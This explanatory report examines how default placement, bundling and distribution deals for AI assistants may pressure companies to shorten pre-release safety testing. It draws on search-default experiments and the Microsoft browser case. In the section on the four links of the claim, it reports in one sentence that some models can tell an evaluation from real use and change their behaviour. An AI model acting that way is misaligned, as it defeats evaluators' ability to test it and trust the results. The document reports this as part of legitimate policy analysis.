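# Default placement, distribution leverage and the timing of AI assistant launches

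## What are defaults, bundling and distribution deals, and what is a rushed launch?

Default placement means a product runs on a device or service without the user choosing it. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Siri, are products that answer questions or carry out tasks. Companies that control an operating system, browser, search page or messaging app can make their own assistant the default there. Other companies pay for the same positions or race to fill them first. One worry is that this competition pushes companies to release assistants before testing them adequately.

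On a Samsung Galaxy phone, for example, holding down the side button starts Google's Gemini by default, according to Samsung's *How to customise the Side button with new features*. Someone who prefers ChatGPT has to find the app, install it and open it. Since March 2025, they can also make ChatGPT the default assistant so that the side button opens it, as Shaik (2025) reported in *You can now summon ChatGPT with side button on Galaxy phones*. Before then, OpenAI's app did not support this.

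Even then, a downloaded rival is an app, whereas Gemini is a feature of the operating system that can read the screen and work with other apps, according to The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android*. The European Commission wrote in *Alphabet specification proceedings* that on Android, which about 60 percent of European mobile users have, Google kept functions such as the long press of the home button and the always-listening wake word for its own services. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open eleven such functions to rivals by August 2027, with one part of the voice function to follow a year later.

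The assistant that a button opens can also change without the user doing anything. Holding the side button on a Galaxy device used to open Bixby, Samsung's own assistant. The One UI 7 update switched the button to Gemini, though owners can switch it back in the settings, according to Samsung's *Why does Gemini work instead of Bixby* (2025). Google has since begun replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on phones. Rao (2026), in *Tired of Gemini?*, described a user who got the old assistant back by uninstalling updates to the Google app and then opening Assistant from the Play Store. Rao does not expect this workaround to last.

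### Positions and the deals that fill them

A channel owner is a company that controls a route to users. A Galaxy phone has two, because Google controls Android and Samsung controls the device and its own software layer. Much of the deal-making in this field is between such pairs. Placement is any favoured position a channel owner can grant, such as a button, a wake word or a prominent spot on the screen.

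The strongest placement is usually the default, the product that runs when the user has made no choice. In its *Final Judgment* (2025) against Google, the US District Court for the District of Columbia defined a default search engine as the one that a browser developer sets to respond if the user "takes no action to select a particular search engine". Preinstallation, which the court calls preloading, is weaker because it means only that the product is on the device when the buyer first switches it on. A preinstalled app can go unopened while the phone's button starts a different product.

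Defaults are set for individual access points, the places where a user starts a search or opens an assistant, such as a browser's address bar, a home button or a voice command. One phone can therefore have different defaults at different access points. The court also counted AI products that retrieve results from a search engine as access points for search, so an assistant can need placement itself and also be a place where a search company wants its engine to be the default.

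Bundling means supplying one product only or mainly together with another. Lawyers call it tying when the buyer cannot get the first without the second. For example, it would be tying if a phone maker could license the Play Store, Google's app store, only by also installing Gemini. The court has barred Google from imposing that condition on devices sold in the United States.

An exclusive contract stops a distribution partner from carrying or promoting a rival product. According to the California Lawyers Association, a court found in 2024 that Google had made contracts for its search engine that were exclusive, in form or in effect, with wireless carriers, phone makers, and browser developers such as Apple and Mozilla.

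A revenue share is a payment to a partner of part of the income that its placement produces. Google and Samsung signed a revenue-share agreement in April 2025 that ran through the end of September. It paid Samsung separately for each device and each access point, and Samsung could decide device by device whether to meet the conditions, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*. A company can pay for placement without requiring exclusivity. Google pays Apple billions of dollars to be the default search option on Apple devices, and the court let Google keep paying partners as long as the deals are not exclusive, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A payment can also contain a bundle. Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, reproduces a banned term that makes a revenue share for placing one Google app depend on placing another.

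Distribution leverage is the use of a strong position in one product or channel to win users for a different product. Concern about it is why the American case about search also covered AI assistants. The US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that it had included generative AI to keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over into the newer market.

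A remedy is a measure that a court or authority orders to restore competition. The American judge rejected a well-known remedy, the choice screen, which replaces a preset default with a list from which the user must pick a product. The European order on Android instead requires interoperability, which means giving rivals access to the same system functions that the channel owner's product uses. The order is based on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the Commission has designated. Phone makers can still choose the preinstalled apps and defaults on their devices under the order, and earn money from that space. A rival may therefore gain the technical means to answer a wake word but still have to compete for the default.

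### Testing before release

Developers do several kinds of testing, on both the underlying model and the product they build on it. The published rules mostly concern the model.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions or help with a cyberattack. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, sets out the steps for the simplest kind in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In these evaluations, software grades the answers. The evaluator first states the purpose of the test and defines the ability to be measured, then looks for existing benchmarks that measure it and still challenge the best models. The evaluator then designs a protocol, experiments with elicitation, writes the code, runs the evaluation and debugs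 it.

Elicitation is the attempt to bring out what a model can really do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the prompt suited it badly, or that it refused to answer. Finding out which can take several rounds of changing the prompt and rerunning the test. If a language model grades the answers, people have to compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

In red-teaming, testers try to elicit harmful behaviour or get around the safeguards. Agentic evaluations measure how a model performs when it uses tools and works through long tasks, which matters for an assistant that can open apps and send messages. In human uplift studies, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have, say, only an internet search.

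Independent outside evaluators do some of this work. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) commit to giving internal and outside evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The European Commission notes that the chapter applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

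Actual windows have often been shorter. Outside access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what evaluators can do in windows of different lengths. With one to three weeks, they can run public benchmarks and basic red-teaming, which tends to find only the obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot build tests for the particular model or repeat tests that failed. Longer access makes both possible, but it takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the release. The model may also change so much in the meantime that the tested version no longer matches the released one.

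Money can only partly shorten testing time. A developer can buy computing power to run many tests side by side, and the Code calls for budgets that allow it. But developers can't debug a run until it has happened, and repairs to the safeguards also need testing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch in February 2026, because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* includes this case in a list of published testing times, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked.

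The last step is staged release, in which the company gives the product to a small group, watches what happens, and then widens or withdraws access. Some testing therefore happens after the first release but before most people have the product. Testing after a full release is a poorer substitute. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers about 1,500 evaluation results that developers reported on their own models. The 13 percent reported after release tended to be more comprehensive, but a model may already be in wide use by the time such results appear. Staged release is difficult when a default reaches millions of phones in one update, unless the channel owner rolls the update out gradually.

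### When a launch counts as rushed

The testing window is the time between when safety testers receive a near-final version and when it is released. It is longer than the time spent testing. According to miclchen, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, received OpenAI's o1-preview on September 3, 2024, nine days before the launch, and finished its evaluations six days later, on September 9.

A launch counts as rushed here if there is evidence of at least one of three things, and evidence that competition was the cause:

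- the company moved the release date forward;
- it cut the testing window;
- it refused a request for more time.

Each of these compares the launch with something else, such as an earlier plan, the company's practice with a similar model or a tester's request. A short window alone does not qualify, because it may have been planned from the start. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, also considers how long safety teams had to consider the results before release. It treats having only a few hours or days as the mark of a hurried approach. If a company tested for three weeks but left a single evening to read the findings, that would be evidence of haste, though it wouldn't show why the company hurried.

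A launch can be fast without being rushed. If a new model is a small revision of one that has already passed a full assessment, a brief check may be enough, and the Code exempts such models from outside evaluation where they are similarly safe or safer. Poor quality doesn't establish that a launch was rushed either. Rao mentions a wave of complaints that Gemini could not handle basic tasks, but these don't show whether Google shortened its tests. A rushed product may also work well. For many models, the developers never disclosed how long outside testers had, so a launch may show no sign of haste simply because no record was published.

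### The claim in four links

The claim that contests for placement cause unsafe launches has four parts:

1. Placement wins users.
2. Companies win or lose placement at particular times.
3. That time pressure shortens testing.
4. Shorter testing lets more harm through.

Any of these four links can fail while the others hold. Someone who gives each link an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain about a 41 percent chance.

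Placement might matter less than companies suppose if people seek out the assistant they like, and the strength of defaults varies from product to product. Or placement might matter a great deal without creating a deadline. Deals to use another company's channel can create one. Samsung's switch from Bixby to Gemini came with a particular update, and the American judgment limits Google's placement deals to a year, so they come up for renewal regularly. A company that owns its channel can wait until its assistant is ready before making it the default.

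A company facing a deadline can avoid cutting back on testing by dropping features, starting the evaluations on an earlier version, hiring more testers, releasing to a small group first or missing the date.

The comparison by Charnock and colleagues gives good reason to expect that more testing time finds more faults, but extra days of the same tests may add little. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for that report. Placement also affects harm, even when no testing time is lost. The Code lists distribution strategy and the number of users among the sources of risk, and a fault in a default assistant will reach more people than the same fault in an app that few have installed.

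Competition on quality can also lead to rushed launches. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the same report, describes companies weighing speed to market against thorough testing under general competitive pressure, and doesn't mention buttons or defaults. For example, two developers might sell models only to programmers, who choose for themselves and can switch at will. If one developer brings a release forward because the other has just published a better model, its launch is rushed for reasons unrelated to placement.

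Blaming a rushed launch on placement requires a link between the launch date and a particular position, such as a contract up for renewal, a phone about to ship, or an operating system release with room for one default assistant. Many launches will be motivated by both placement and pressure from rivals' models. In those cases, the question is whether the company would have picked the same date if the position had already been settled. The answer affects which remedies would help. A ban on exclusive deals does nothing to slow a company that is hurrying because its rival's model is better, and it could make that company hurry more by letting in more rivals.

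## How much does a default change what people use?

Defaults strongly affect which search engine people use, but making people choose a default changes very little. The best evidence is a field experiment on American desktop users, which Allcott, Castillo and colleagues reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They paid one group of Google users to make Bing their default for two days, and about two in five were still using Bing two months later. When they had another group choose a default, about one in a hundred moved to Bing.

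This supports the first step in the argument, that default placement brings in users, at least for search engines. The effect is less clear for assistants, because ChatGPT gained most of its users without being anyone's default.

### The search experiment

The researchers recruited participants in March and April 2024 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey-takers. All of them used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop and searched mainly with Google or Bing. In total, 2,354 people installed a browser extension that logged when they searched, on which engine, and whether they clicked on a result or an ad. It also collected two weeks of earlier search history and kept recording for two months. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, because the researchers dropped those who searched very little, whose answers didn't match their recorded searches, or who left early. About 96 percent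 were Google users, and the researchers assigned them at random to a control group or one of three treatments:

- The control group learned how to change their bookmarks, which has nothing to do with search.
- The Active Choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default. The survey then walked them through the browser settings.
- The Default Change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days and doing at least 90 percent of their searches on it. After that they got no further instructions.
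- The Switch Bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to make an active choice.

Only 1.2 percent of the 149 Google users in the Active Choice group, or about two people, moved to Bing. With a group that small, the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

In the Default Change group, 81 percent took the money. Of those, 66 percent were still on Bing after one week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months.

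Out of 1,000 Google users, then, about 12 would switch to Bing if they had to choose a search engine. If offered the $10 instead, 810 would change their default, and about 373 of those would still be using Bing two months later. Bing's measured share of searches in the whole Default Change group, including people who refused the offer, was similar, settling at 40 percent after four weeks.

In the Switch Bonus group, 58 percent of the Google users offered $10 switched to Bing. When the switchers had to choose a search engine two weeks later, with no more money on offer, 33 percent kept Bing. That is about 191 of every 1,000 users offered the $10, compared with 12 who would choose Bing without having tried it. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share of searches to 31 percent, but $25 raised it only to 74 percent, so many people hardly care which search engine they use, while some care a great deal.

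A paid change differs from a factory default in several ways. People in the Default Change group had agreed to the change and had just learned where to find the setting. Someone who buys a new computer may not know that the setting exists, which should make them more likely to keep the default. On the other hand, the participants had to give Bing a proper trial to earn their $10, while a buyer can go straight to Google's website. Some participants may also have stayed with Bing because they thought the researchers wanted them to. About a fifth of people refused the offer, whereas a factory default applies to everyone. Using a model that accounts for some of these differences, the researchers estimate that about 46 percent of Chrome users would use Bing if it were the factory default.

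### Effort, inattention and never trying the rival

A default can keep users in three ways. Changing it may take effort, which economists call a switching cost. People may not think about the setting at all. Or they may keep underestimating a rival because they never try it.

Allcott and colleagues built a model to separate these mechanisms. In simplified notation, the rival's share among people who start with a given default is:

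share = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention to the setting, and q is how much better people believe the rival is, which is negative if they think it is worse. c is the switching cost, spread over time. Tastes differ, so S gives the fraction of attentive people who would prefer the rival at a given value of q − c.

The switching cost is estimated by comparing the Active Choice group with the control group. Walking people through the settings removes nearly all the effort of switching, but hardly anyone then switched, so effort can't have been what was stopping them. The model's estimate of the cost is 0.4 cents per two weeks, which is indistinguishable from zero.

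The estimate of inattention comes from the two paid groups, of which only the Switch Bonus group had to choose a search engine again. Four weeks in, Bing had 22 percent of searches in that group and 40 percent in the Default Change group. Much of that gap is due to people who preferred Google but didn't switch. In the model, an estimated 34 percent of users are persistently inattentive (95 percent confidence interval 20 to 41 percent). Everyone else has an 82 percent chance of considering which search engine to use in any two-week period, so about 97 percent of them do so within four weeks. This fits with Bing's share levelling off after about a month.

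To measure learning, the researchers compared the Switch Bonus and Active Choice groups. Both chose freely, but the Switch Bonus group had the chance to use Bing for two weeks first. In the model, the median Chrome user who has never used Bing would want to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks. After trying it, the same person would want $2.99. This 21-cent difference is small, but it changes many choices because so many people are close to indifferent.

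Participants' own explanations fit the model. Among those who stayed with Bing after the two-day change, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38 percent said they wanted to keep using it. Among those who kept Bing after the two-week trial, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. The experiment can't fully separate getting used to Bing from discovering that it is good, but the researchers found that their predictions of market share barely depend on which explanation is right.

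They then used the model to estimate how various changes would affect the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing. The last column of the table shows consumer surplus, which here means the dollar value users get from their search engine.

| Change | Google's share | Effect per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Everyone knows how good Bing is | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
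| No switching cost, inattention or wrong beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Bing as default on all browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points, but it would cost the average user about $73 a year. The loss falls on people who strongly prefer Google and never get round to switching back. Its size depends on the strongest preferences, which the researchers capped at $25 per two weeks, the largest payment they had offered. Raising the cap to $50 increases the loss to about $110.

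Most people on Chrome would pick Google if asked, so Google's default there mostly matches what they would have chosen. Its main effect is that they never try Bing. That may help explain why Google pays so much for defaults elsewhere. By the same logic, much of a default's value to a new assistant would come from getting people to try it.

This might discourage a company from releasing a poor product early. Bing benefited when people tried it because it was better than they expected, but people who try a bad assistant will find out that it is bad. The Gemini user in Rao's account who went back to Google Assistant had apparently found that Gemini was bad.

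Another part of the experiment suggests that this penalty may be small, at least in search. For half of the Google users offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page. Those who accepted the offer rated Bing lower than other participants did, but its share fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. That drop is within the margin of error, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Badly ordered search results are also a milder fault than an assistant sending a message to the wrong person, so a faulty assistant might lose more users.

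### How far the result reaches

The experiment covered only desktop computers, because parts of it wouldn't work on phones. Allcott and colleagues note that switching may be harder on phones and in search bars built into an operating system. Their participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engine for $10. Reweighting the sample by age, income and education gave similar results, but reweighting can't correct for traits the researchers didn't measure. The researchers also followed participants for only two months.

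The model also treats each person's browser as fixed. Windows computers come with Edge, which uses Bing by default, but many owners install Chrome instead. People can therefore leave a default search engine without changing the search setting.

Three of the five authors have worked at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation. Microsoft supplied data from Bing but had no right to review the paper, according to the authors' summary in ProMarket.

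Other research also finds that asking people to choose changes little. Vasquez Duque (2026) concluded in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* that forced choices typically change the behaviour of no more than 2 percent of people. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that would gain from choice menus, had predicted a much larger effect. It tested menus on 12,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and estimated that the menus would reduce Google's share of mobile search by 16 to 22 percent (Axios, *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults*, 2020). But people may not keep using what they pick in a test.

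A newer experiment could fill the gap for phones. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer describe a study with fifteen groups, six on desktops and nine on iPhones. Kandula presented it at a Georgetown University conference in February 2026, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Digital Competition Conference 2026* (2026).

Both kinds of device have a control group. A second group must change its search engine and keep the new one for at least seven days, and a third must change but can switch back at any time. A fourth must pick a default but can choose the one it already has. A fifth gets information about DuckDuckGo and encouragement to consider it. A sixth group, on desktop, installs a DuckDuckGo extension that changes the default automatically.

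The other iPhone groups run a Shortcut, a small automated script. For three of them, it displays a menu of search engines. The first menu lists Google, Yahoo, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, the second puts Google last, and the third leaves Google out. For the final group, the Shortcut sets DuckDuckGo as the default. The researchers later check which changes have lasted, and at both stages they ask participants how good they think the search engines are.

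The paper gives no results because Kandula and colleagues wrote it in September 2025, while they were still collecting data, but its design allows a close comparison with the desktop findings. If phones work like desktops, few people should leave Google when they see the full menu, and many of those the script switches to DuckDuckGo should still be using it at the follow-up. If many people leave Google once a menu makes switching easy, switching costs on phones are probably larger than the near-zero figure for desktops.

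The automatic change is also closer to a factory setting than the manual one in the desktop experiment. But the iPhone study may exaggerate how well a new default lasts. The consent page for Princeton University's *Search Engine Engagement Study*, which lists Mayer and Cohney as the study's leaders, asks participants to remove the Google app during the study. On an ordinary iPhone, people could open that app to get back to Google.

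The evidence from phones is mostly indirect. In trial slides from its case against Google, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) argued that search defaults create a sizable bias and that most people choose a search engine out of habit. It also noted that Apple Podcasts accounted for more than 80 percent of podcast listening on iPhones. That fits a strong default effect, but some of those listeners may like the app.

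### Do assistants work the same way?

ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and Gemini has reached a similar scale. OpenAI had no operating system or established search page where it could put ChatGPT, so most people had to seek it out. Google, by contrast, distributed Gemini through its channels, including the side button on Galaxy phones.

ChatGPT's growth shows that an assistant can reach an enormous audience without being the default. It doesn't show that defaults are weak, because ChatGPT might have grown even faster as one. Gemini's numbers are hard to interpret because they combine people who sought it out with people who got it by holding down a button, and because Google was also improving the product as its audience grew. It would be more informative to compare how Galaxy owners used Gemini and ChatGPT just before and just after the One UI 7 update assigned the side button to Gemini.

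Defaults may have a smaller effect on people who already use ChatGPT. In the search experiment, changing the default worked partly by introducing people to a product they had underrated. ChatGPT's users already know what it is like, so a Gemini button can't prevent them from learning that. The experiment's few Bing users were in a similar position, since most people have used Google at some point. When the researchers made them choose a search engine, 14 percent moved to Google. Paying other Bing users to try Google for two weeks before choosing made no clear difference.

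Google Maps is another example of people returning to a product they know. After Google removed a one-click link to Maps from its desktop search results in the European Union, people searched for "google maps" instead, and desktop visits to Maps hardly changed, according to Platform Papers' *Is Competition Really Only One Click Away?*

People can also use several assistants. In the desktop experiment, only 6.6 percent of users made more than a tenth of their searches on an engine other than their default. But an address bar sends every search to one engine, while a phone can have both ChatGPT and Gemini installed. Someone might use the side button to set a timer and open ChatGPT to draft a letter, in which case the default assistant would get only their quick requests.

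*Models V. Markets* criticises the American court's reliance on user inertia in the Google search case. It argues that default effects vary with how hard a decision is to make, which depends partly on how long a new product takes to learn, whether users can take their data with them and how easily they can switch back. It points out that people regularly use several search and answer services and override defaults that don't suit them. It also cites Google's weak position among AI answer engines as evidence that defaults don't protect an incumbent, though Gemini's growth has made that example less persuasive.

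Allcott and colleagues' results only partly fit that account. Many people who preferred Google went back to it. But a large minority stayed with Bing because they forgot to change back or couldn't be bothered, even though switching took almost no effort. That is hard to explain entirely as a sensible response to the effort of deciding.

Some people switch away from a default that annoys them. DuckDuckGo's iPhone installs rose by an average of 33 percent week on week during a backlash against AI in Google Search, according to EMARKETER's *DuckDuckGo rides anti-AI backlash as Google Search shifts toward genAI*. But DuckDuckGo had only 1.74 percent of the US search market in April, so even a large percentage increase involves few people.

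Apple's use of Gemini in Siri is a different kind of placement. *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) describes the agreement for Gemini to power AI features on iPhones as an extension of Google's default deals to assistants. The agreement may bring Google a lot of usage, but if people think of the product as Siri, they may learn little about Gemini and have no particular reason to open Google's own app afterwards.

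Memory could make AI assistants harder to leave than search engines. Bing works about as well on the first day as it does a year later, so a person who stops using it gives up little. An assistant may store months of conversations about someone's job or health and have access to their email and calendar. A replacement would start without most of that.

A stored history could keep people from switching assistants even if it is worth little to them. In the search model, correcting people's beliefs about Bing was worth only 21 cents per two weeks to a Chrome user, yet it reduced Google's overall share by about 9 percentage points. If assistant users were as close to indifferent as search users, a stored history worth 21 cents per two weeks would be enough to cancel a gain of that size for a rival.

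Memory would make a Gemini button less likely to win over people who already have a long history with ChatGPT, but it would strengthen the default for people new to assistants. The first product they use would build up a history that they would leave behind if they switched. Google has a further advantage with people who already use its email and calendar. A channel owner therefore has a reason to offer people its assistant before they settle on another one.

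That advantage would shrink if people could move their history from one assistant to another. But a right to take the data may not be enough. Cooper and Arnao note that businesses have struggled to use the unstructured data that customers bring with them.

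## How did control of distribution shape the browser and mobile search races?

Control of distribution helped Microsoft overtake Netscape in web browsers in the late 1990s, and later helped Google keep almost all mobile searches. Control of distribution also sped up some launches and delayed others. Microsoft hurried to get its first browser into Windows 95, but later held back Windows 98 to include a new browser. It also delayed Netscape by withholding technical information. In mobile search, the leading product already existed, so companies competed over contracts instead of release dates.

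Much of the detail about the browser race comes from the antitrust case that the United States and a group of states brought against Microsoft in 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson heard evidence for 76 days and issued the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* in November 1999. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit removed Jackson from the case in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) because he had secretly given interviews to journalists, but it found no actual bias and let his findings of fact stand.

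### Why a browser threatened Windows

In the late 1990s, Windows had at least 95 percent of the market for operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs. Jackson found that an "applications barrier to entry" protected this share. People want an operating system that runs many programs, but developers write programs for the one most people already have, so a new operating system can't get the programs it needs to attract users.

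IBM tried to compete with Windows by launching OS/2 Warp in late 1994 and spent tens of millions of dollars courting developers. At its peak, OS/2 had a tenth of the market and about 2,500 programs, while Windows had more than 70,000. In 1996, IBM gave up trying to win over developers.

Netscape's browser, Navigator, offered a way around the barrier. Netscape released it in December 1994, and it quickly became the most popular browser. It ran on top of Windows, so people could adopt it and keep their existing programs. It also had its own programming interfaces, ready-made functions that other developers could build on. Netscape had adapted Navigator to more than fifteen operating systems, and a program that relied only on Navigator's interfaces would run on all of them. If enough developers wrote such programs, buyers could choose an operating system on price and quality.

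Navigator also carried Java, a technology from Sun Microsystems that let one program run on many kinds of computer. The threat was still remote, since Navigator and Java together offered fewer than 1,000 interfaces, compared with nearly 10,000 in Windows 98. But Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned colleagues in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". Franklin Fisher, the government's economist, also argued that browsers could develop into operating systems (*Testimony of Franklin M. Fisher*).

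This threat explains why Microsoft would spend heavily on a browser it gave away. A company with a monopoly on one product often has little to gain from taking over an add-on, because a good add-on from someone else makes the main product more valuable. By that reasoning, Microsoft should have welcomed Navigator, which made Windows just as useful for the internet as Microsoft's own browser did. The reasoning fails when the add-on might eventually help people do without the main product. Bundling a rival add-on can then pay for itself even if it never earns anything:

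worth of the campaign = (reduction in the chance of losing the monopoly) × (value of the monopoly) − (cost of the campaign)

Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year developing its browser, Internet Explorer, and about $30 million a year marketing it. If losing the Windows monopoly would have cost Microsoft $10 billion, a year's spending of $130 million was worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of that loss by more than 1.3 percentage points. Jackson thought Microsoft would have built a browser and included it in Windows even without a threat to that monopoly, since customers wanted to use the web and IBM had announced the same plan for OS/2. But he concluded that Microsoft would not have paid so many other companies to favour the browser.

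### The deadline in 1995

In the fall of 1994, Microsoft planned to include basic internet connections in Windows 95 but no browser. It then decided to build one, and five or six developers were working on it in early 1995. As late as June, Microsoft had not decided to include the browser in Windows and was planning to sell it in a separate package of extras.

On June 21, 1995, Microsoft executives met Netscape's leaders and proposed that Netscape leave the Windows 95 browser platform to Microsoft. Netscape did not commit to this. Two days later, a Microsoft manager wrote that the company had to "work extra hard" to get its browser onto the disks for PC makers. In July, Microsoft included Internet Explorer 1.0 in the first version of Windows 95 that it licensed to PC makers.

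This is fairly strong evidence that a contest for placement created a deadline. The browser had to be ready when PC makers received Windows 95, or new computers would reach buyers without it. Microsoft could have offered it later as a download, but downloads were slow over a telephone line and many people found them intimidating. Internet Explorer 1.0 was also plainly worse than Navigator, according to Jackson, but that may simply be because a small team built a limited product. The findings don't show that Microsoft moved the browser's completion date forward or shortened its testing. Microsoft hurried the distribution, but the evidence doesn't establish that the launch was rushed in the sense used here.

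Microsoft also controlled when Netscape could launch. Navigator needed a Windows 95 programming interface for making dial-up connections, and Netscape asked for it at the June meeting. A Microsoft representative said Netscape could have it immediately or in three months, depending on how the meeting ended. Windows 95 went on sale in August, but Microsoft didn't release the interface until late October. As a result, Netscape's Windows 95 browser came out well after the operating system and missed most of the holiday season.

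Intel had a similar experience with software that improved sound and video on its processors. Microsoft complained that Intel hadn't tested the software enough, and that customers would blame Microsoft or the PC makers for any faults. Jackson accepted that these concerns were genuine, but found that Microsoft was more worried about Intel offering developers an alternative to Windows, and would not have pressed Intel so hard otherwise. Intel stopped promoting the software in July 1995. At the end of 1998, Microsoft had still not delivered some of the capabilities Intel had been ready to offer. A channel owner's request for more testing can therefore be both reasonable and a way to keep a rival out.

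### PC makers and internet providers

Microsoft concentrated on the two ways most people got a browser: buying a new PC and signing up with an internet provider. Both gave people a browser without any effort on their part. Mailing out disks worked badly by comparison, since recipients used fewer than 2 percent of them as intended.

PC makers had to license Windows, and the licence barred them from removing Internet Explorer. They could add Navigator, but a second browser meant more testing and more support calls from confused customers, and three calls could wipe out the profit on a PC. When Compaq replaced the Internet Explorer icon with one for an internet provider that used Navigator, Microsoft threatened in May 1996 to end Compaq's Windows licence. Compaq put the icon back in June.

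That spring, Microsoft also began to bar PC makers from changing the screens that buyers saw when they first switched on a computer. Manufacturers had used those screens to run tutorials, register buyers and promote internet services that often came with Navigator. Hewlett-Packard complained in March 1997 that the restrictions had increased support calls and that its registration rate had fallen from the mid-80 percent range to the low 60s. It said it would choose another supplier if it had one.

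Microsoft rewarded companies that cooperated. When Compaq agreed to favour Internet Explorer, Microsoft guaranteed it lower Windows prices than any other PC maker. IBM and Gateway kept shipping Navigator and paid more. By January 1998, Navigator was shipping with only four of the 60 product lines that Microsoft counted across large PC makers.

Microsoft had to bargain with internet providers. It gave them Internet Explorer free, while Netscape charged $15 to $20 a copy. In September 1996, it added a free kit for customising the browser, nine months before Netscape had a comparable one. It also offered ten large providers a listing in a Windows sign-up tool if they promoted Internet Explorer and limited other browsers, usually to a quarter of the copies they distributed.

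The most important deal was with America Online (AOL), the largest provider. In March 1996, AOL agreed to build its software around Internet Explorer and to keep other browsers below 15 percent of what it shipped. In return, Microsoft put AOL in a folder on the Windows desktop, even though AOL competed with its own online service, MSN. The contract also created deadlines for the browser's developers, because Microsoft promised to deliver particular features of Internet Explorer 3.0 by set dates. Jackson didn't report whether the developers cut anything to meet them.

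AOL had technical reasons for its choice too. Microsoft had built its browser in components that AOL could fit inside its own software, while Netscape had only promised to do so. But AOL also wanted to offer Navigator to customers who preferred it, and the agreement made that difficult. The share of AOL's subscribers whose software included Internet Explorer rose from 34 percent in January 1997 to 92 percent a year later.

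### How much of the shift did distribution cause?

Internet Explorer caught up with Navigator in less than three years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied mainly on estimates that Microsoft used internally and on counts by AdKnowledge, an advertising company that recorded which browser displayed each of its ads.

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Source of figures |
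|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Above 80% | About 5% | Microsoft |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | AdKnowledge |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Microsoft |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | AdKnowledge |

Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, presented surveys in which Navigator's share held steady at about 55 percent for much of 1997. Jackson rejected them because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's own executives had used very different numbers.

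Better quality explains part of Internet Explorer's gain in share. Jackson thought the gain would probably not have happened if Microsoft hadn't improved the browser enough that ordinary users saw little difference between it and Navigator. But its share began rising quickly after version 3.0, which was roughly as good as Navigator, and months before version 4.0 started to win a significant number of reviews. In early 1998, Microsoft said in an internal presentation that many customers still had no strong reason to switch. This timing suggests that once the browsers were about equal, people used whichever was easier to reach.

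Distribution deals varied in their effects. The Windows sign-up tool produced only 2.1 percent of new internet subscribers over two years. Jackson found too little evidence that Microsoft's agreements with dozens of websites had much effect on Navigator's share. The AOL deal probably mattered far more, because it changed the browser inside software that millions of people already used. But AOL's subscribers tended to be less experienced, so they may have been unusually likely to keep the browser that came with the service.

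Navigator kept gaining users while its share fell. AOL, which agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998, relied on an estimate that Navigator's American users had increased from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million. The loss of share still defeated Netscape's larger ambition, because developers would treat Navigator as a replacement platform only if they expected it to become the standard. Jackson found that Microsoft had delayed, and might have ended, the possibility that Navigator and Java would break the Windows monopoly. He did not find that they would have broken it without Microsoft's campaign.

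### Why Microsoft held back Windows 98

By late 1996, some Microsoft executives doubted that a better browser would be enough. James Allchin argued that Netscape would keep winning if the two browsers competed separately, and that Microsoft needed to use its advantage in Windows. In January 1997, his colleague Paul Maritz agreed to delay Windows 98 until Internet Explorer 4.0 was ready to go into it.

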